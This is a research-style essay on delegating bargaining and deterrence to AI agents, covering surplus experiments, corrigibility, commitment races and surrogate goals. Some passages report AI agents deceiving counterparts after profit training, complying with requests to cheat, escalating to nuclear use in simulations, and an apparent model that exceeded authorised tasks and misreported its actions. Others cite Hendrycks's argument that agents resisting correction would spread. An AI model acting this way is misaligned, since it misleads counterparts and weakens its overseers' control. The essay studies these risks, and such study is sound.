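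Patience was the setting that most affected how the agents divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation that the design could explain. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor. Each extra round of talks reduced the value of a deal by 10% at a factor of 0.9 and by 60% at 0.4. Both agents knew both discount factors. In negotiations between different providers' top models, buyers received 80.6% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 46.1% when the seller was. Theory predicts 91.4% and 13.1%, a much wider gap.

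A firm can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the firm is, which makes the agent a delegate with different goals. Liang and Xu gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while the other side's agent stayed at 0.9. They then calculated which setting would have earned the most for a principal whose true factor was 0.9 or 0.7. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each setting.

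| Principal's true factor | Side | Best to tell the truth | Best to seem less patient | Best to seem more patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | 5 | Not tested |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | 0 | Not tested |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The last row fits the usual argument for a tough delegate, since most sellers who disliked delay did better with agents that minded it less. The results for buyers fit less well. Five models earned more for a patient buyer when prompted to be less patient, perhaps because talks with impatient buyers ended sooner. A firm that relied on theory alone could therefore choose the wrong setting for its model.

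The other side's settings never changed in response, and Liang and Xu left to future work the case where both principals choose patience. They also cite two studies in which people wrote the agents' prompts. Imas and colleagues (2025) found that differences between the people carried over into the results. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition with 286 prompt writers, and its results suggested that prompt strategy was a central influence. But a prompt can contain tactics as well as goals, so neither study isolates the effect of choosing a different goal.

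### Training agents for profit

A firm could also train its agent by rewarding it for the money it makes. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with agents that haggled over ten cheap products such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller named prices and sent messages. They traded at the midpoint between their prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, and earned nothing if they failed to agree.

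Before any training, five models played 320 games each. In some games, one side was given both sides' price limits, while the other was given only its own limit and the range of its opponent's possible limits. The uninformed side did better with every model, although theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the surplus | Uninformed seller's share of the surplus |
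|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this result more simply than Schelling's advantage of ignorance would: the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, and the informed ones moved towards them. The informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but these did not win them better prices. Another language model scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies and 2 was neutral.

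Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus. Training only the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and training only the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. With the stronger method, the average price was higher than the most the untrained buyer should have paid. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

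When the same model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals. The two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus in games where only one side knew both limits. This resembles the loss in the painting example when both principals send tough delegates. But the reward matched what each principal wanted, and no principal chose a goal to influence a rival, so the experiment tests how training changes an agent's behaviour. It suggests that firms could end up with aggressive agents simply by training them to make money.

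### Knowing what the other side wants

Strategic delegation also depends on the rival's agent using what it learns about the delegate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, in which neither agent, either one alone, or both received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. On the scale below, 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

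| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. In its written reasoning, the seller usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but it then conceded on them without asking for much in return. The final price depended more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring both agents to state what they would give and what they wanted in exchange did not make the agreements more efficient.

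Cosentino and colleagues drew the preferences at random, so these results concern only the agents' behaviour. They still matter to a principal deciding whether to reveal her agent's goals. A buyer facing an accommodating seller might gain by announcing exaggerated preferences, though the experiment did not include false ones. The advantage would disappear if sellers switched to a model that bargained better, and developers have already released newer models than those tested.

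### How often people hand over control

People may not want to give an AI agent full authority even when it could help them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate acted without the player's approval. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

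For another game, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. When the delegate was available, players used it for 48.5% of their offers and 26.4% of their responses to other people's offers. About 35% of players never let it make an offer.

Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups in an earlier study without AI. Zhu and colleagues call this increase significant in their abstract, but it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10).

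The experiment measured how willing players were to delegate, not which goals they would give a delegate. Players could not change the delegate's goals, and others in the group could not tell when someone was using it, so nobody could gain a commitment advantage. The instructions did not mention that the AI tended to trade better than people, and players who trusted AI more at first used it more. Firms that have seen an agent's results might therefore delegate more readily than these players did.

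## Whether rivals would deploy more aggressive or less corrigible AI

A principal can make an AI delegate more threatening by giving it more aggressive goals or by giving up the power to stop it. An AI system is corrigible if it lets its principals correct it, override it, retrain it or shut it down. Aggressiveness and corrigibility are separate properties, since a company may keep full control of a ruthless negotiating agent or lose control of a mild one. A rival therefore has to consider both the agent's goals and whether anyone would stop it.

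Aggressive goals give little commitment by themselves if the principal can override the agent, because an override works like renegotiation. A rival that expects the principal to cancel a threat will ignore it, as firm 2 did in the quantity market when it expected firm 1's owner to change her manager's contract. The option to override also undermines a gentle delegate, because if a firm's soft pricing leads a rival to charge more, the firm's owner would then want to lower her own price.

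### What it costs to remove the override

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a rival is about to challenge a state over a disputed island. The state loses 4 if it yields and 10 if it retaliates, so its leaders would yield, and the rival knows this. Now suppose the leaders hand the decision to an AI system with orders to retaliate, but keep the power to cancel those orders. Once the challenge came, they would lose 6 less by cancelling. The rival expects them to cancel, so it challenges anyway, and the state still loses 4.

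Now suppose the leaders give up the power to cancel and the rival can verify this. If the system deters 90% of challenges and retaliates against the rest, the state's expected loss from challenges falls to 0.1 × 10 = 1. But nobody can correct the system if it goes wrong, for example by retaliating against an attack that never happened. If such a failure has probability *m* and costs *L*, the state gains only if

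1 + *mL* < 4.

With *L* = 1,000, *m* must be below 0.3%. The limit is lower if the system deters fewer challenges or if a challenge was already unlikely.

| Chance of a challenge without the system | Share of challenges the system deters | *m* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 60% | Never pays |
| 10% | 90% | 0.03% |

At 60%, the system retaliates so often that using it is as bad as yielding every time, even if it never malfunctions. The last row is probably closer to most real disputes, because a system on permanent alert can fail even in years without a challenge.

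A state could also give a human commander authority to retaliate, instead of yielding or delegating to an AI system. The commander might deter 80% of challenges and have a 0.01% chance of starting a disastrous war by mistake, for an expected loss of 2.1. An AI system that deters 90% of challenges but has a 0.2% chance of starting such a war has an expected loss of 3, which is better than yielding but worse than relying on the commander.

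The rival would discount the threat if the leaders kept an emergency switch for malfunctions, because anyone who can shut the system down to repair it can also shut it down to avoid a war. An unreliable switch would be more useful. Suppose the rival gains 4 from a concession and loses 10 from retaliation. It then won't challenge if the chance of retaliation is above 4/14, or about 29%, so a switch that fails 30% of the time would still deter it. If the system still deters 90% of challenges and the switch also stops 70% of malfunctions, *m* can be as high as 1.1%. However, the rival has to believe that the leaders won't make the switch more reliable once a crisis begins.

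People can also make mistakes when they intervene. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) summarises a model of groups that must contribute enough over several rounds to avoid a shared disaster. Some players choose each contribution themselves and sometimes slip. Others choose a strategy for an artificial agent, possibly the wrong one, and the agent carries it out perfectly. The groups with agents avoided disaster more often over a wide range of error rates. This is an argument against constant interference, but it is weaker evidence about a system whose rare failures do hundreds of times more harm than the disputes it is meant to settle, because players in this game can lose only the money they started with.

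### Two systems facing each other

Suppose two hostile states face the choice in the island example. For each system, *m* is 0.2%, and both states lose 1,000 if either system fails. The table gives the first state's approximate expected loss.

| | Rival keeps its override | Rival removes its override |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its override | 4 | 6 |
| State removes its override | 3 | 5 |

Each state does better by removing its override whatever the other does, but if both remove theirs, each loses 5 instead of 4. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever *m* is between 0.15% and 0.3%. Below that range, both states gain from having the systems, and above it neither wants one.

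The table is optimistic because it assumes the systems fail independently and still deter 90% of challenges. One system's false alarm could set off the other. If the challenger has also handed its decisions to a system nobody can stop, it may be unable to back down when it meets a credible threat.

Both sides can also make threats before either has seen the other's, which is called a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that the demands are incompatible.

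For example, suppose two AIs are dividing 100 and would split it equally if neither made a commitment. If only one locks in a demand of 60, the other accepts 40. If both do, they get nothing. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each locks in the demand 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of cases and average 48 each. If they can demand 90 instead, each does so 80% of the time, so they clash in 64% of cases and average 18 each.

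In other equilibria, one side always commits and the other always gives way, but each side would want to be the one that commits. An AI that locks in its demand early enough for the other side to see it gets the larger share for certain, so both sides have a reason to hurry. This leaves them less time to find out what the other is doing. The danger comes mainly from low corrigibility, because if the principals could still overrule two greedy agents, the agents might clash at first but the principals could settle afterwards.

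### Does competition favour fewer constraints?

Principals might end up with more aggressive or less corrigible AI without planning to influence a rival. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition will spread AI agents with undesirable traits. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since firms will use different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed.

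Hendrycks describes a hypothetical scenario in which one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent generally does better because it can break the law when the opportunity is good, even if it seldom does. Agents that resist correction spread too, by persuading their overseers that an accessible off-switch makes them less reliable. This does not require malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

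*The Selfish Machine* objects that people choose which AI systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, as breeders did with domestic animals, so even a ruthless market might favour docility. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), by one of the paper's authors, repeats the paper's warning that AI systems could be very dangerous if they escaped human supervision. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much control the people selecting AI systems will keep. Buyers have a reason to avoid agents whose lawbreaking hurts them, but much less reason if they profit and the harm falls on others.

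Hendrycks's point about options also leaves out how other people respond. Schelling's house buyer did better with fewer options, and an AI agent that visibly cannot cheat may too.

### Constraints that earn cooperation

Ao and Wu modeled this possibility. People meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they prefer to cooperate with anyone they expect to do the same. Nobody can see another person's type.

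Without AI agents, cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, and even then everyone might defect. Ao and Wu then let each person choose between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one. Both are free, and each person sees the other's choice before playing. A cooperator with the unconstrained AI will cooperate with someone who has the moral one, because that person can't defect. Some cooperators therefore adopt the moral AI as long as cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population.

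If they make up a third, Ao and Wu's formulas give the following results.

| Type of person and AI | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with the moral AI | 20% | 1.0 |
| Cooperator with the unconstrained AI | 13% | 1.4 |
| Selfish person with the unconstrained AI | 67% | 1.8 |

Everyone would have received a payoff of 1 without the moral AI, so nobody is materially worse off and most people gain. But selfish people gain the most, because they can exploit anyone whose AI cannot defect. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time. The share of cooperators therefore falls towards a sixth, and use of the moral AI falls towards zero.

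In Ao and Wu's model, the constrained AI eventually disappears, as it does in Hendrycks's argument, but for a different reason. The constraint attracts users because it makes others cooperate. It fails because this success changes the preferences of the human population, while the two kinds of AI stay the same.

Ao and Wu also examine what happens when the constraint is harder to see or less reliable, or when people can refuse to deal with each other:

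- If people see each other's choice of AI only 80% of the time, the constraint wins less cooperation. Adoption stops when cooperators fall to about 21% of the population instead of 17%, so more of them survive.
- If the constraint fails 10% of the time, its users can occasionally defect, while others still trust them. This makes the moral AI more attractive, and adoption continues until cooperators fall to about 15.5%.
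- If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses the unconstrained AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral one and earns 3. Selfish people then have no advantage, although other equilibria still favour them.

The option to refuse probably matters most for firms, which usually choose their trading partners, whereas states can seldom choose their adversaries. A buyer may insist on agents that cannot lie about a product, and sellers would then need such agents to make a sale.

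The moral AI also works only because its user can't override it, so low corrigibility can make promises credible as well as threats. The developer could still keep the power to correct the agent's faults, because the other side only needs to know that the user can't make it defect. In the island example, the state has no neutral party like the developer to rely on.

### Machines that make more machines

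In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) reached a much bleaker conclusion about markets. In their model, AI runs firms that produce consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine inherits the software of the one that made it. Small errors can produce software that devotes slightly too much output to making more machines.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for machines with faulty software. Firms then use those machines less, and the faulty software dies out. If buyers have only a noisy signal of a machine's performance, however precise, the only stable outcome is that machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

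This happens because the smallest faults are the hardest to price. Suppose a fault of size *x* adds 10*x* to the rate at which a machine spreads, while lower prices subtract 400*x*². A fault of 0.1 gains 1 and loses 4, so it disappears. A fault of 0.01 gains 0.1 and loses 0.04, so it spreads, and another small fault can then build on it. Bagwell's example of commitment is similarly sensitive to small errors in observation.

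In Ely and Szentes's model, nobody retrains a faulty machine or checks how far the machines have drifted over time. Every firm is too small to affect prices, and no owner chooses a delegate to influence a rival. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on competition alone to keep AI aligned, and it makes the ability to correct machines after purchase more valuable.

### What people ask of artificial delegates

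Experiments give some idea of which agents people choose. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten private die rolls and paid them more for higher reports. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. The table gives the approximate results, which were similar in two studies with 597 and 801 participants.

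| How participants reported the rolls | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine | 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

People asked for more cheating when they did not have to request it explicitly. The last figure somewhat overstates the difference, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. Still, a firm's managers might deploy a ruthless agent just by telling it to maximise profit, without deciding they wanted one.

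In a further study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they were paid to follow instructions, whereas language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicitly prohibiting cheating on the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often.

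Nobody in these studies was trying to influence a rival, and the sums were a few cents per roll. The results support Hendrycks's view that some principals will loosen an agent's constraints for profit. They also suggest that replacing human delegates with machines could remove people who would have refused.

Delegation can also make people more generous. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 460 people played in groups of four. Each started with 40 coins, and the group had to contribute 80 over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had kept. Some players chose their contributions each round. Others programmed an agent beforehand and could not change it until a second game.

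When players could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them but were not significantly more likely to reach the target. Groups with agents gave about 92 coins on average in the first game, 12 more than necessary, and about 80 in the second, after players had revised their agents. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, groups without agents succeeded 91% of the time in both games, and groups with agents did significantly worse.

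Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, had already found that people who used artificial agents acted more for the good of the group. One explanation is that they commit themselves before seeing anyone else behave selfishly. In the later experiment, this commitment had a drawback, since players with agents could not make small corrections as the target approached. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

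### What firms would want

Competition between firms does not always favour aggressive AI agents. The sign rule implies that a firm's owner gains from an aggressive agent when firms compete by setting quantities, but from a gentle one when they compete by setting prices.

Either kind of agent is more credible without an override, but the gains are small compared with the possible losses. In the earlier examples, the only owner to commit gained 50 in the quantity market and about 7 in the price market. Suppose an uncorrectable failure would cost the firm 10,000. Removing the override would pay only if the chance of failure were below 0.5% in the quantity market and 0.07% in the price market. A firm that can build a reputation through repeated dealings has even less reason to take the risk.

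Companies that develop AI also compete on speed. If one developer's haste makes the others hurry, their speeds are strategic complements and each would do better to appear cautious, but if it makes the others give up, each would do better to appear unstoppable. Nobody has measured which is more common, and a developer may slow down for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

AI developers did not simply race to remove constraints in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI thus accepted a delay that its main rival was not matching. By late September, the heads of both companies had called for slower development.

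OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions.

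OpenAI continued the product line. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that the company was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It said the new model's documents followed users' directions more closely, which is a narrower claim than saying the model stays within its authority.

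The episode suggests that a developer will give up some time in the market to keep an agent controllable. But an agent that oversteps its instructions is a poor product for most customers and gives them no advantage over rivals. OpenAI's decision therefore doesn't show what a developer would do if a customer wanted an agent that visibly could not back down.

### Automated retaliation by states

States have more to gain from such a commitment, because a single challenge can threaten their survival. The Soviet Union came close to making one with Perimeter, a system that entered service in the 1980s and was meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep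 bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack in the way Schelling's theory requires. It could still reassure Soviet leaders that they would not have to launch at the first warning, which might prevent a war caused by a false alarm.

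Governments have since said that they will keep people in control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that outsiders cannot easily check. They also leave room for AI in early warning and military advice, where a mistaken assessment could influence the person making the final decision. But a government that wanted its rivals to believe nobody could stop its retaliation would have little reason to make such statements.

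Simulations suggest that language models would make risky delegates in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set more recent models against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides were credible.

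The simulations had no real stakes, and no government had chosen the models' goals, so the results are weak evidence about systems that states would build. But they cast doubt on the assumption in the island example that a credible system deters 90% of challenges. If the challenger is also an AI and backs down less than 60% of the time, removing the override would leave the state worse off even if its own system never malfunctioned.

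## Agreements, disclosure and surrogate goals as ways out

In the quantity market, each owner earns 288 if both reward sales and 400 if neither does. In the island example, two states lose 5 each if both remove their overrides and 4 each if both keep them. In both cases, the principals would be better off if none of them altered their delegates, but none will hold back alone. The table compares four possible remedies.

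| Remedy | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement to limit delegates | Each side learns of a breach in time to respond | Delegates can change faster than anyone can check them |
| Disclosure of delegates' goals or instructions | Rivals can verify what they see and act on it | Being seen is what makes an aggressive delegate useful |
| A surrogate goal, which makes a delegate mind a harmless substitute for a real harm | The delegate treats both harms alike, and the other side believes this | The principal overrides the delegate, or picks a tougher one because conflict now costs less |
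| Delegates designed to work well together | Developers can measure cooperation as well as obedience | Each principal still gains from an uncooperative delegate |

### Agreements to limit delegates

Breaking an agreement of this kind is profitable only if the other side notices. Suppose both owners in the quantity market promise to reward their managers for profit alone. If firm 1's owner secretly sets α at 0.625, her profit falls from 400 to about 344. It rises to 450 only if firm 2's manager sees the contract and cuts output.

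The agreement can hold if firm 2's owner also finds out before the managers choose output. She would then set her own α at about 0.72, leaving firm 1 with 295. A breach is unprofitable if her chance of responding in time is more than about one in three. In the island example, a state that removes its override loses 3 if its rival does not follow and 5 if it does, compared with 4 under the agreement. The rival therefore needs a better than even chance of following in time to deter a breach.

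A state could get around this by preparing in secret and revealing its system in the middle of a crisis, so inspectors would have to look for preparations too. Limits on an AI agent's goals are especially hard to police because a firm can rewrite its instructions in seconds. It is probably easier to check that a missile cannot be launched without two officers.

Some agreements would also be undesirable. If owners in the quantity market agreed to stop rewarding sales, customers would pay higher prices, and competition law might forbid the agreement.

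### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

Inspections that protect an agreement can also tempt states to break it, because they make removing an override visible. A state that removes its override in secret deters nobody, since other states don't know it has done so. If states had to open their systems to inspection but had not agreed to keep their overrides, each could prove that nobody could stop its retaliation. Inspection is therefore safer when the agreement also limits what the inspected party may do.

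For firms, the effect of disclosure depends on how they compete and what instructions they can give their delegates. The table shows each firm's profit in examples from earlier sections.

| Situation | Goals or instructions hidden | Goals or instructions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity market, contracts based on profit and sales | 400 | 288 |
| Price market, the same contracts | 1,422 | 1,481 |
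| Choice between 15 and 20 units, with instructions that can depend on the rival's | 400 | 400 or 450 |

The increase in sales-based pay after the 2006 US disclosure rule fits the first row. The last row is the prisoner's dilemma in which programs read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the same solution for human delegates with public instructions.

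Even perfect disclosure may not prevent a clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people whose AI assistants can read each other's code and are arranging a meeting. Agreeing on slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. They get nothing if the assistants disagree. Each principal expects the other's assistant to ask for its principal's favourite slot but give way to any assistant that always insists on a different one. Both therefore choose assistants that insist on their favourite slot regardless of the other's code, and the meeting never happens.

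### A threat against something harmless

A surrogate goal makes this kind of failure less harmful without requiring either side to give way. The principal gives the delegate an extra goal so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

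*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's business leaves the local market. Bob has left the decision to an AI agent. Suppose leaving would cost Bob $200 and be worth $200 to Alice, and the advertisements would cost him $500. Suppose also the agent gives in to 60% of such threats, and Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses.

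On average, Alice gains 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80 by making the threat, and Bob loses 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 500 = $320.

Suppose Bob's agent minds Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 60% of the time, but if it refuses, Bob loses nothing.

| Alice's threat | How often the agent gives in | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
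|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 60% | $80 | $320 |
| Burn $100, which the agent minds equally | 60% | $80 | $120 |
| Burn $100, which the agent knows is harmless | Never | −$100 | $0 |

In the last row, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. The surrogate goal protects Bob only because his agent takes it seriously.

If Bob's agent minds both harms equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent mind the burning of $95 as much as $100 of advertisements, which would raise Alice's average gain from the harmless threat to $82. He could instead make the agent less willing to give in to threats about advertisements, but Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues point out that this could backfire if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal.

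Bob's agent leaves Alice as well off as before and changes only what she threatens. An agent that never gave in would leave her worse off, so she might respond by committing herself to carry out every threat, and Bob would then lose $500.

### Improving the outcome without predicting it

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea of surrogate goals. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a change in the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would have played under the original instructions.

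In one example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil. Each country's delegate can demand the desert or give it up, with or without raising an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates will raise one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war. The two governments could instead forbid armies and tell their delegates to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Whenever the delegates would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands and nobody fights.

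This relies on two assumptions about how delegates play:

- They never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options does not affect their other choices.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

The governments must also make their instructions conditional on each other's. Otherwise, one government could send an army against a country that had agreed not to raise one.

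Agreeing on a compromise in advance can be hard because the principals may disagree about what would happen without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which each delegate can dare or swerve. Principal 2 also has an option to concede, which gives principal 1 a payoff of 8 and principal 2 nothing. Principal 2's delegate would never choose it, but the principals can use it if they also agree on a side payment.

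| What the delegates choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it | What the principals do under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery between both daring and both swerving |
| Only delegate 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Principal 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Only delegate 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Principal 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Principal 2 concedes and receives 4 |

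If each principal expects the other's delegate to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5. Both would reject a coin toss to decide who dares, because it is worth only 3 to each. But neither can lose from the agreement in the table, whichever of them is right. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the delegates face the same strategic choice as before. The principals have to keep a clash costly, because making it harmless without changing anything else might lead the delegates to dare more often.

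Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let principals promise to burn money or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. With such contracts, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. In their tests on randomly generated games, side payments in particular made improvements more common and larger. All these methods require binding promises, which firms can often make through contracts but hostile states usually cannot.

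### Objections and replies

**Less harmful conflict may encourage tougher delegates.** Suppose Bob can choose an agent that gives in to only 40% of threats. Without a surrogate goal, choosing it would raise his average loss from $320 to $380. With a surrogate goal, it would lower his average loss from $120 to $80 and reduce Alice's gain from $80 to $20. If Alice expects Bob to switch to the tougher agent, she will not want to go along with the surrogate goal.

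The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two tests for whether a principal has avoided this problem. The first is whether he makes the same demands as he would if the other side refused to take part. The second, stricter test is whether he makes the same demands as he would if he had known about the refusal before setting them. A principal would pass the first test but fail the second if he demanded 60% of a resource whether or not the other side took part, but would have demanded only 50% had he known from the start that it would refuse. The Center has not settled which test is necessary. Adopting the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions might satisfy both, because a delegate that really minds the substitute harm would then choose the demands.

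**The principal has a reason to interfere.** Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob loses $200 if his agent gives in and nothing if it refuses, so he would like to override it. If Alice expects him to do that, she will threaten advertisements instead. So Bob has to give up control over how his agent responds to threats. This may be less dangerous than giving up all control, but a general off-switch would let him back out of the commitment.

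The Center would also like developers to let an AI system adopt a surrogate goal without human approval if the system cannot reach any humans, for example after a war. The Center considers the risk of this exception minimal. But the system would have to judge whether the exception applied, and developers have good reason to be wary of rules that let an AI change its own goals.

**The two sides may want different improvements.** In the meeting example, replacing every clash with slot 3 would help both principals, but each might hold out for a replacement that favours them. DiGiovanni and colleagues examined this problem for players who each choose the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other's program. The programs in their paper first work out what would happen under both sides' original plans. If the result would be wasteful, each program lists the alternatives it would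 accept, and they switch to one on both lists.

DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that players are willing to use such programs if they are sure that others will not punish them for it. Under similar assumptions, each player also prefers a program that secures at least the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1 for each principal, so they would at least meet in slot 3. A principal loses little by offering this fallback, because the other side gets no more from it than it would if the principal gave in completely.

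These results assume that programs can read each other exactly and that players choose them independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues worked, has since identified a flaw in the published program. It offers the fallback even to a rival who bargains harder because of it, so the rival risks little by demanding more. The Center thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

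### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

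They tried four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer harmless threats as it would answer real ones.
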